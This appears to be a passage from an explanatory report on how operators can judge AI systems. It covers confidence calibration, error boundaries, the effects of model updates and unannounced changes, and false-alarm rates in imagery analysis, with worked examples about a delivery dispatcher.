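The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 conjectures, but it solved 9, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.51. Part of the gap may arise because the model had to pick conjectures it rated at 50% or more, and such a list tends to include the ones it overrated.

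The estimates were still informative, since the model solved a larger share of the conjectures it rated highly. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Conversely, estimates can be well calibrated but useless for ranking. A routing program that is right 75% of the time and always displays 75% is perfectly calibrated, but the dispatcher can't use that number to tell which routes to doubt.

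### Where the number comes from

An image classifier typically computes a score *s* for each possible label and converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

*p*_k = exp(*s*_k) / Σ exp(*s*_j)

Scores of 3 for "truck", 1 for "car" and 0 for "building" give shares of 84%, 11% and 4%. These shares only compare the three labels with each other, so an image of a haystack also gets one of the three labels, possibly with a high share. The formula does not guarantee that the network is right on 84% of the images to which it gives a share of 84%, so someone has to check this on images with known labels.

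There are three common ways to get a figure from a language model:

- **Token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so one can read off the probability it gave to "yes". Companies often don't provide these probabilities. They can also mislead if the model reasons in writing before it answers. Once it has written "the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, whether or not C is right.
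- **Repeated sampling.** One can ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. This takes ten times as much computing, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.
- **Stated confidence.** One can simply ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model and needs only one run, but the figure is more generated text, and may partly reflect how people usually write about confidence.

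*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence in GPT-4o and two Llama models. The two measures had similar calibration errors, though stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. But the models reasoned before answering, so the token probabilities had the problem just described.

### How well calibrated language models are

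Across 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, Michael and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The gap depended on difficulty. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current minimum age, then gave the chance that the guess was close. When guesses had to fall within one year, their stated confidence averaged 34%, but the true chance was about 10%. Within 20 years, it averaged 81%, and the true chance was 92%. Confidence fell too little as the task got harder, so it was most inflated on the hardest guesses, where an operator would most need a warning. Models trained to reason at length did much better on this test, with an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the others.

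Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. It graded them by Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the model's stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration.

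A model's stated confidence may not indicate whether it is right on a particular task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging which answer a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. The paper cites Xie and colleagues, who attribute some overconfidence to training for reward, which pushes confidence up, whereas models trained to imitate text tend towards calibrated confidence.

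Can people learn to correct for a miscalibrated system? Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, with feedback after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When the scale ran backwards, so that high confidence meant a wrong answer, 44% of people failed to learn it. Li and Steyvers describe the correction as

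log[*v* / (1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*c* / (1 − *c*)]

where *c* is the stated confidence, *v* is the accuracy the person expects, *b* is baseline trust and *w* is sensitivity to the number. People started with *b* at about 0.6, which means they treated a stated 50% as roughly 65%. These were favourable conditions for learning, as the AI's right and wrong answers had very different confidence levels and people got immediate feedback. The dispatcher finds out hours later how one route went, and never learns about the others. The designer, who has records of thousands of routes, is in a better position to fit the correction and display the corrected number.

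### Numbers, words, alarms and ranges

A numerical confidence level is precise, but people may find it hard to interpret. A phrase such as "highly confident" is quicker to read, but one person may take it to mean 70% and another 95%. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording lowered people's acceptance of an AI's answers without improving people's accuracy.

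How a system expresses its confidence seems to matter less than one might expect. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with advice from a simulated aid that was right 93% of the time. In two experiments the aid gave a colour and a rating of the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In another it gave only the colour. The ratings produced no detectable benefit. A number like 2.14 may be hard to interpret, but Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, found similar performance with likelihood ratios, confidence ratings, words, and words combined with a graphic.

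Graded alarms, which might distinguish "possibly too high" from "too high", have a mixed record. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) found better performance with a four-level alarm than with an on-off alarm, and several later studies also found a benefit, but others found none. The National Academies committee cites an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1994) in which the way confidence was shown affected how long people took to decide.

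A range is a good way to show uncertainty about a quantity. If a system predicts that a van will arrive at 13:40, the dispatcher may expect it to meet a 14:00 deadline, but a range of 13:20 to 14:10 shows that it may be late. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review by Bhatt and colleagues as evidence that people make better decisions with a range and a best estimate than with the estimate alone. The National Academies committee also cites benefits of showing uncertainty to drivers who may have to take over from automation.

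### The 2024 study of transparency and confidence

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested confidence labels and a more transparent display in the same experiment. In it, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could discover the vehicle, and conditions such as rain along the way. A simulated aid recommended one vehicle as Plan A and was right 75% of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B, and then learned which was right.

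For 100 missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave to each factor. For the other 100, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor and how it had calculated the scores. If the aid had not accounted for the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart, so a careful participant could spot the error. Some correct recommendations also contained a harmless error, which stopped people from rejecting Plan A whenever they saw any mistake.

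About half the participants (67) also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned beforehand that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate. In every 100 missions, 45 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones.

| Display | Labels | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct choices (calculated) |
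|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less transparent | No | 85% | 72% | 82% |
| Less transparent | Yes | 87% | 72% | 83% |
| More transparent | No | 91% | 73% | 87% |
| More transparent | Yes | 91% | 73% | 87% |

The more transparent display helped people accept correct advice (p < 0.001) but did not help them reject wrong advice. People also made correct decisions faster with it and reported lower workload. The labels had no significant overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload, trust or perceived usability.

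Participants did respond to the labels. They accepted 91% of the right advice when the aid was highly confident and 87% when it was somewhat confident. They rejected 64% of the wrong advice when it was highly confident and 74% when it was somewhat confident. Low confidence made them more likely to reject both right and wrong advice, but not significantly better at telling the two apart. They also took longer to make correct decisions when confidence was low, about 12.0 seconds compared with 10.3 seconds when it was high.

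### Why the labels could not help by themselves

Imagine a participant who looks at nothing except the recommendation and its label. If Plan A has a 60% chance of being right, Plan B has a 40% chance, so she should accept Plan A. She should also accept it at 90%. Each label appears half the time, so her accuracy will be

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75

She would get the same 75% by accepting all the advice without reading the labels. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a label can change a choice between two options only if it gives the advice less than a 50% chance of being right.

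Now suppose "somewhat confident" had meant 25%. She should then switch to Plan B, which would be right 75% of the time:

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.825

Accepting everything would give her only 57.5%, so the labels would be worth 25 percentage points.

Something similar happened in an earlier study, with a much better result. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator, with a neural-network aid to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw its continually updated confidence and had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low. Some pilots said they always rejected low-confidence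 advice. This means rejecting the advice that is right too, but it is a good rule if there are only two options and the advice is wrong three times out of four.

According to slides by Taylor, the pilots' display showed both the current level of confidence and how it had changed over time. Pilots who saw it were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. A label that appears once, before a final choice, can't help people do this. Being able to reverse a response was important because wrong advice about icing had led to worse performance than no advice in an earlier simulator test with 27 pilots, described by Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002).

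Labels of 90% and 60% can also be valuable when one mistake is worse than the other. If wrongly accepting advice costs *R* times as much as wrongly rejecting it, the operator should reject the advice when

*R* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

Accepting advice that is 60% likely to be right is the better choice only if wrongly accepting it is less than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. For advice that is 90% likely to be right, the threshold is 9 times. If wrongly accepting a route leaves a hospital without blood, and that is five times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the dispatcher should accept the 90% routes and reject the 60% ones. In the 2024 study, both mistakes counted equally.

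### When the operator has evidence of her own

The participants could also study the map, and in practice missions without the aid they chose correctly 82–84% of the time. Suppose a participant is right 82% of the time, her errors are independent of the aid's, and she disagrees with a recommendation. The chance that the aid is right is then

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

where *p* is the aid's confidence and *q* is her own accuracy. For a "somewhat confident" recommendation this comes to 25%, as low as the pilots' low-confidence advice, so she should trust her own judgement. For a "highly confident" one it is 66%, so she should give way to the aid.

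Without labels, she would know only that the aid is right 75% of the time. She should then follow her own judgement whenever they disagree, which gives her 82%. With labels she could reach

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.86

So the labels could have raised accuracy by about four percentage points with the less transparent display, but participants gained about one. When the aid was highly confident, they chose correctly about 86% of the time with this display, but would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

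Bartlett and McCarley found the same reluctance to defer. Their participants classified about 84% of images correctly alone and 90% with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Someone who gave their own judgment and the aid's the proper weight would have reached about 96%. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, found that performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

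The calculation for the vehicle task assumes that people are just as accurate when the system is unsure, but often they aren't. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but didn't improve their decisions, because people also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. If fog makes a satellite image hard for a classifier, it probably makes the image hard for the analyst too. She needs information the classifier lacks, such as a radio report from the area.

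### Settling the decision or directing the checking

An operator can also use the system's confidence to decide where to spend her time. Suppose the dispatcher receives 100 recommendations with the same labels as in the 2024 study and has time to check 20 of them by phone. Each check shows her whether the route is good, and she can fix it if it isn't.

| Which 20 she checks | Bad routes she expects to find (of 25) |
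|---|---|
| A random sample | 5 |
| Only "somewhat confident" routes | 8 |
| Only "highly confident" routes | 2 |

If she could check 50, she would find all 20 bad routes among the "somewhat confident" ones and raise accuracy from 75% to 95%. The same labels that were worthless to someone who could only accept or reject are now worth a great deal, because a 40% chance of error justifies a phone call even though it doesn't justify rejecting the route. More generally, a check is worth making when

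(1 − *p*) × *L* > *C*

where *L* is the loss from a wrong output and *C* is the cost of the check. If a bad route costs an hour and a check costs 15 minutes, she should check the 60% routes but not the 90% ones. If a check costs three minutes, she should check both.

Tatasciore and colleagues expected the labels to work partly by prompting people to look harder when confidence was low, so that the more transparent display would then show them the error. But the labels were no more useful with that display than without it. Perhaps participants had little need for a prompt, because they had one task and enough time to examine every recommendation. Tatasciore and colleagues note that people had a second task at the same time in some of the studies that found benefits from graded alarms. An operator with several vehicles to watch may therefore gain more from confidence labels than these students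 did, though the experiment didn't test this.

Using confidence to direct checking also demands less of the system, because the operator needs only an informative ranking to decide what to check first. The numbers themselves have to be roughly right only if she uses them to accept or reject advice. ChatGPT's estimates in the mathematics study were inaccurate as probabilities, but a mathematician could still have used them to choose where to start. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and only 5 of the other 70. Some models' confidence had no relation to their accuracy, so a designer should test the ranking on the actual task before relying on it.

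This approach lets confident errors through. If the dispatcher checks only the "somewhat confident" routes, she will never find the five bad ones among the rest, and she won't notice if the number rises to fifteen. She should use a few of her checks on a random sample of the "highly confident" routes. She would catch few errors this way, but over time she would learn whether routes rated at 90% confidence are still right about 90% of the time.

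## What the system can do, and how that changes when it learns

A system's ability is how often it gets a kind of task right, regardless of its confidence in any single output. Suppose the routing program's vans arrive on time on 95% of dry-weather journeys but 60% of journeys during floods. On a flooded morning, the dispatcher's screen may still show 90% confidence in a route, because the program calculates that figure from traffic data and has no information about flooding. If someone has recorded how often vans arrived on time in earlier floods, the dispatcher should rely on the 60% instead.

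A system's success rate depends on how one groups the cases. The 60% might combine 85% on high ground with 20% beside the river, and knowing both rates would help the dispatcher more. But narrower groups contain fewer cases. If the records cover only ten riverside journeys, 20% means two successes, which is weak evidence for a rule.

### The error boundary

The error boundary separates the cases a system gets right from those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write it as a function

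*f*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) → {true, false}

where *x* is the input, *h*(*x*) is the system's output, and the value is "true" if the output is right. The operator's mental model is her guess at this function, based on the features she can see. If the program fails on roads with blocked drains and she has no information about drains, its failures will look random to her.

Bansal and colleagues studied which boundaries people can learn. They paid online workers to judge whether objects on a simulated production line were defective. A simulated AI system called Marvin, with planted errors, recommended an answer. Accepting it earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. Workers could instead press a button that computed the right answer, which earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. The researchers generated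 the rule for defects at random, so workers had no expertise to draw on and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

Workers generally improved with practice. One worker, whose Marvin always failed on small circles, first learned to override it on small red ones, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter.

Workers scored higher when one combination of features described the failures ("red and square") than when two did ("red and square, or small and circle"). Scores generally fell as the number of features per object rose. Randomness in the failures also made learning harder. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, but never on others, workers still improved over time. But when it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, the share of workers choosing correctly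 stayed close to 50%.

The payments may partly explain this last result. When Marvin is right 85% of the time, accepting its advice earns on average

0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent

compared with 4 cents when it is always right. Workers therefore had little reason to learn when to accept. Each condition also had only about 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the worst-performing quarter to remove people who weren't trying, so the average person may learn more slowly.

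Bansal and colleagues recommend considering the error boundary when choosing between models, even at a small cost in accuracy. Suppose one routing program is right 90% of the time, with failures that look random, and another is right 85% of the time and fails only in floods. With the first, a dispatcher who accepts everything gets 90%. With the second, she can plan the flood routes herself. If she is right on 90% of those, the total is

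0.85 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 98.5%

An operator who knows which conditions make a system fail can sometimes prevent those conditions. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers built failures into the players' AI assistants. One assistant stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure the enemies elsewhere.

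### Uneven ability in current models

The boundary of a language model is much harder to describe than Marvin's. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try. A stricter consistency score estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four versions four times. The same five averaged 86% on this score, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

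GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its errors had been spread evenly and at random, its consistency score would have been only

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70%

The actual score is much higher because the failures were concentrated on a few questions. Failures were still hard to predict within a family of similar questions, even though this concentration should make the boundary easier to learn. In 61–85% of the families where a top-12 model failed at all, it failed on only one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. An operator therefore learns less than she might expect from trying a model on a similar question.

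Her own sense of difficulty is also a poor guide. Across 19 types of question, people's accuracy and the models' accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People found logical deduction hardest, but models almost always got it right. Models did worst at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found relatively easy. People and models answered partly different questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary work.

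AI systems' abilities are uneven, so it is risky to generalise from one task to another. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), someone who sees an AI system do well may expect more of it on the next task, even if that task is substantially different. A dispatcher might watch a model solve a hard scheduling problem and then trust it to count the vans in a photograph.

Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, so a rough rule of checking whatever a model reads from an image can still help. But how much checking those readings need depends on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency score was 8 points lower on questions with images than on text-only questions, while Claude Fable 5.1's was 46 points lower.

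### Telling people where a system fails

Marvin's users had to discover its failures by losing money. Training can present those failures together so that people see what the failures have in common. It also needs contrasting examples, because a trainee who sees only failures on small red circles may learn the wrong rule, as the worker in the experiment did at first. She should also see small blue circles that the system gets wrong and large red ones that it gets right. If a system's failures share no visible feature, more examples won't help much.

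Designers can also state the conditions in which a system works. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls such statements "behavior descriptions", meaning details of how an AI system performs on particular groups of cases. Developers test the system, work out what it has learned and tell users. For the dispatcher, "less reliable during floods" is more useful than "less reliable on inputs unlike the training data", because she can see whether there is a flood. But developers can only describe weaknesses they have found, so if a description doesn't mention snow, that may only mean nobody tested the system in snow.

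A third method is to have software detect unfamiliar input. It can measure how far each new case is from the nearest examples in the training data and give a warning if that distance exceeds a set limit. Even a good detector may produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 journeys are unlike anything in the training data, and the detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the others. It will give 18 genuine warnings and 49 false ones, so only 27% will be genuine.

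Familiarity is also an imperfect sign of ability, since an unusual journey may be easy to plan and a familiar-looking one may differ in a crucial way. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered version it was given. A detector could easily have let these questions through because they closely resembled familiar ones.

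### Asking the system whether it can do the task

A system can also estimate its own competence before it starts a task. An operator could use this estimate to decide whether to delegate the task, whereas confidence in a finished output comes too late for that.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All the models overestimated their success, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. In a second test, models could accept or decline each of nine paid tasks, chosen so that the model could solve about half. They earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. As failures accumulated, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the tasks, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made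 almost no profit. The models' choices were reasonable given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

Overestimation also affects agents that do longer tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult software repairs. They then asked a second copy of each model to review its finished work:

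| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Reviewers that saw the finished repair were, if anything, slightly worse at telling successes from failures than those that saw only the task and the existing code, although the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair raises the reviewer's confidence. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made the estimates more realistic. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, it lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs equally, which an operator could have done by subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate.

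Estimates of success may be least realistic for the models that most need help. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on command-line tasks and found that predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 points for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

A model's general description of itself is no better. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pushback or misuse a tool. The answers correlated at just 0.04 with what the models did. Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" then did just as well, at 0.28. The answers reflected knowledge of AI systems in general, not of the particular model. An operator who asks an assistant about its weaknesses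 may therefore get a sensible list that doesn't fit that assistant.

Training can improve a model's assessment of its own abilities. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, best balanced accurate self-assessment with keeping the model's problem-solving ability. The improvement carried over to the unfamiliar settings tested. But such training can also change what the model can do, so the researchers had to compare each model's estimates with its new ability. For a task that comes up often, a record of past results is a simpler guide to what the model can do.

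### When the system gives no warning

The hardest case is a system whose outputs give no sign that it has reached its limits. The National Academies committee identifies this case as a research need. A routing program that has never processed a flood might plan a route through one with the usual confidence. Asking the program for a warning wouldn't help, because it would need the same missing information to give one.

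A second system's opinion helps only if its weaknesses differ from the first's. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict success before any work began, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right, so the agreement would usually have misled an operator who relied on it.

The warning may therefore have to come from outside the system. For example, a flood alert from the weather service could automatically switch the routing program to "advice only", regardless of the program's confidence. This works for hazards that someone has anticipated. For others, the dispatcher herself has to notice that the situation is unusual.

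### Static and learning-enabled systems

An operator can learn once where a static system makes errors and pass that knowledge on to a colleague. A system that keeps learning can change, so her experience with it can become misleading. Endsley concludes in her slides that designers "can't just train once and be done".

An operator's knowledge can go out of date for four reasons, and the last applies to static systems too:

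| What changes | Example | Who can know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The delivery company retrains its program on last winter's journeys | The company, which chose the date and the data |
| Vendor updates | An outside supplier replaces the language model behind the program | The supplier, and its customers if it tells them |
| Memory or personalisation | The program learns that one dispatcher dislikes the motorway | Possibly nobody, unless it keeps a readable record |
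| The world | A new housing estate changes the morning traffic | Anyone who compares recent results with earlier ones |

A vendor can change a system's ability without changing the model. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning that Gemini 4 Carbon did before answering, its consistency score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Its score on visual questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A vendor that cut reasoning to save money could therefore make some tasks much less reliable while leaving others almost unaffected.

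An update can improve a system much more at some tasks than at others. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the consistency score on visual questions rose from 30.5% to 62.4%, while the score on reasoning and language hardly changed. Someone who had learned never to use 5.1 on photographs would be too cautious with 5.2.

Memory creates a different problem, because two dispatchers who started with identical programs may have different ones a month later. One dispatcher's advice about the program could then mislead the other, and the vendor's tests don't exactly cover either version. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the "same" agent may not follow the same policy over time.

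### How a better system can give worse results

Bansal and colleagues also studied what happens when an update moves the error boundary. They measure backward compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

Suppose the old routing program was right on 800 of 1,000 journeys and the new one is right on 850. Accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, but 80 of the 800 journeys that used to go well now fail. The compatibility score is

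*C* = 720 / 800 = 0.90

The new program also gets 130 of the 200 old failures right, which is why its total is higher.

How this affects the dispatcher depends on what she had learned. If she accepts every route, her results improve from 80% to 85%. Now suppose she had learned the old boundary perfectly, and planned the 200 difficult journeys herself with 90% success:

| | Program's routes that succeed | Her own routes that succeed | Total |
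|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 800 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 98% |
| New program, before she learns its boundary | 720 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| New program, after she learns its boundary | 850 of 850 | 135 of 150 | 98.5% |

When the program improves by five percentage points, her success rate first falls from 98% to 90%. Once she has learned the new boundary, her success rate rises to 98.5%, only half a point above where it started, although she also has fewer routes to plan. For every 100 journeys she handles before adjusting, she has eight fewer successes than she would have had at the original rate, and she needs 1,600 journeys afterwards to make up for them.

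These numbers assume that she knew the old boundary perfectly, so the typical loss is smaller than they suggest. Still, Bansal and colleagues found that real teams can perform worse after an update that makes the system more accurate but is incompatible with users' expectations. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) therefore treats compatibility as a goal of updating.

The score doesn't measure how easy the 80 new failures are to recognise. If they all involve one bridge, a single sentence can warn the dispatcher, but if they are scattered across the county, she may never learn to recognise them. The score also counts a late delivery of bandages the same as a late delivery of blood.

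Calculating the score requires knowing which outputs are right. *RADE* (2026) describes a statistic for language models that is easier to calculate because nobody has to mark the answers. It is the probability that two versions respond to the same request with different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person, so it can reveal a change in policy. But if both versions of the routing program always recommend a route, the statistic will be zero, even though 210 of the 1,000 journeys have changed from success to failure or the reverse. *RADE* therefore recommends also checking correctness.

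### Unannounced changes in language models

Compatibility scores are little use to a customer who doesn't know that an update has happened. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 online services from 10 providers for over four months. Every hour they sent each service the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little even without an update, so the researchers looked for unusually large shifts between one set of 24 readings and the next.

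The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services. That is about one change per service every 14 months, but the rate varied by provider, and OpenAI's 19 services had none. Of the changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, where users might expect more stability. The method can't distinguish a new model from a change in software or hardware, and a shift in probabilities doesn't necessarily affect a model's ability. It also works only on services that reveal these probabilities. But the researchers estimate that hourly checks on one service would cost only about 14 cents a year, so a customer could use the method as an alarm that triggers a proper test.

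Some providers announce changes, but in ways that are easy to miss. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents of nine model providers. All nine offered versioned names for their models, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. One general name, "deepseek-chat", stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Eight providers kept a public log of changes, but fewer than half documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions. None of the seven with a consumer chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running.

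Customers may also have trouble checking for themselves. None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests. Six had terms that restricted benchmarking or included wording about competing products that might restrict it. One person did the scoring, and a colleague checked the evidence. The study covers only what providers make public, so some may keep better records internally.

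### Keeping the operator's knowledge up to date

**Compatible updates.** A developer can add a penalty during training for new errors on cases that the old version got right. This may reduce accuracy somewhat, but it protects what operators have learned about the system. Even so, if each monthly update keeps 98% of the remaining original successes and none of the lost ones return, only 0.98¹² ≈ 78% will be left after a year. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the one that operators trained on, as well as with last month's. Compatibility doesn't help when the world changes and the old behaviour is no longer right.

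**Change notices.** A notice that accuracy has risen from 80% to 85% could make the dispatcher trust the system more just when 80 familiar journeys have become unsafe. A better notice would show her what has changed. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested this with 280 people in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025). Participants corrected a simulated agent as it collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each round of corrections, the agent received an update that could make it better or worse. Some participants then compared the old and new versions on the grid where they had just made corrections, while others compared them on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most.

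When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the same grid again. People were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration, so asking which they liked would not have revealed the better one. Another group received only a text notice but had to accept every update, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can judge from a notice alone.

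The researchers could find the most revealing grid because they could score both versions exactly. To do the same for a real system, a developer needs test results. If an update has both gains and losses, the developer should show examples of each, since the largest difference might be an improvement that distracts from a new danger.

**Retraining people.** Retraining is the obvious remedy after a large change, and it is worth the time if the new version will last. With weekly updates, operators might still be learning one version's boundary when the next version arrives. Marvin's user needed about 45 rounds, with immediate feedback after each, to learn a simple rule. Combining several small updates into one release would give people longer to benefit from what they learn.

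**Staged release.** Before anyone relies on a new version, a company can run it alongside the old one and compare their outputs. It can then introduce the new version for low-risk work. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies test and explicitly adopt language models, as they do other software components. The supplier has to keep the old version available in the meantime. If the new version fails on 10% of the cases the old one handled correctly, a random test of 30 of those cases has a 96% chance of including at least one failure. Finding out what the failures have in common will take many more cases. *RADE* recommends testing on both a fixed set of cases and a fresh set, since an unchanged system will keep passing old tests even if the world has changed.

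**Displays of recent performance** can reveal any of the four kinds of change, including unannounced ones. The National Academies committee cites a review which found that information about a system's reliability helps people calibrate their reliance on it. But the display has to cover enough cases. If the program is normally right 80% of the time, its score over 50 journeys has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, so a drop to 70% could easily be chance. Over 200 journeys the standard error is under three points, but a dispatcher who sends 20 vans a day would need ten days to collect that many.

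A single overall figure would also have misled the dispatcher about the update, because it would have risen from 80% to 85%. She needs separate figures for the kinds of journey she treats differently, such as those over bridges. Each separate figure will take longer to become reliable than an overall one, so after a known update it is safer to check more routes than to wait for the figures to change.

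## Imagery analysis

Imagery analysts look for things such as vehicles in satellite or drone images, mines in sonar scans, or tumours in X-rays. An AI system can search the images first and mark what it finds, and the analyst then decides whether each mark is right.

An imagery analyst judges thousands of separate items, most of which contain nothing of interest, and the system takes no actions for her to predict. The main difficulty is that nothing on the screen indicates that a target was missed. Unlike a dispatcher, who eventually hears about a late van, she may never learn about a missile launcher that she and the system both overlooked.

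An unmarked image may contain no targets, it may be too blurred to read, or the system may never have searched it. To tell these apart, the analyst needs to know which images the system searched, which targets it was set to detect and whether the images were clear enough to show them. She also needs to know what the system tends to confuse with a target, and how often it misses targets and raises false alarms. Most of the controlled studies on these questions are medical, and there a biopsy or a later diagnosis can reveal a miss. Satellite analysts often have no equivalent check.

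### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose a system searches 100,000 tiles (small squares cut from satellite images), of which 100 contain a target. It detects 95% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of the empty tiles.

| | Target | No target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alert | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The share of alerts that are real is

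95 / 1,094 ≈ 8.7%

An analyst who knows only that the false alarm rate is 1% may think that an alert is 99% likely to be right. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. This system classifies 99.0% of the tiles correctly, but a system that never raised an alert would score 99.9%.

Finding all 100 targets would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. The analyst needs to know what share of alerts are real and to have an estimate of how many targets the system has missed.

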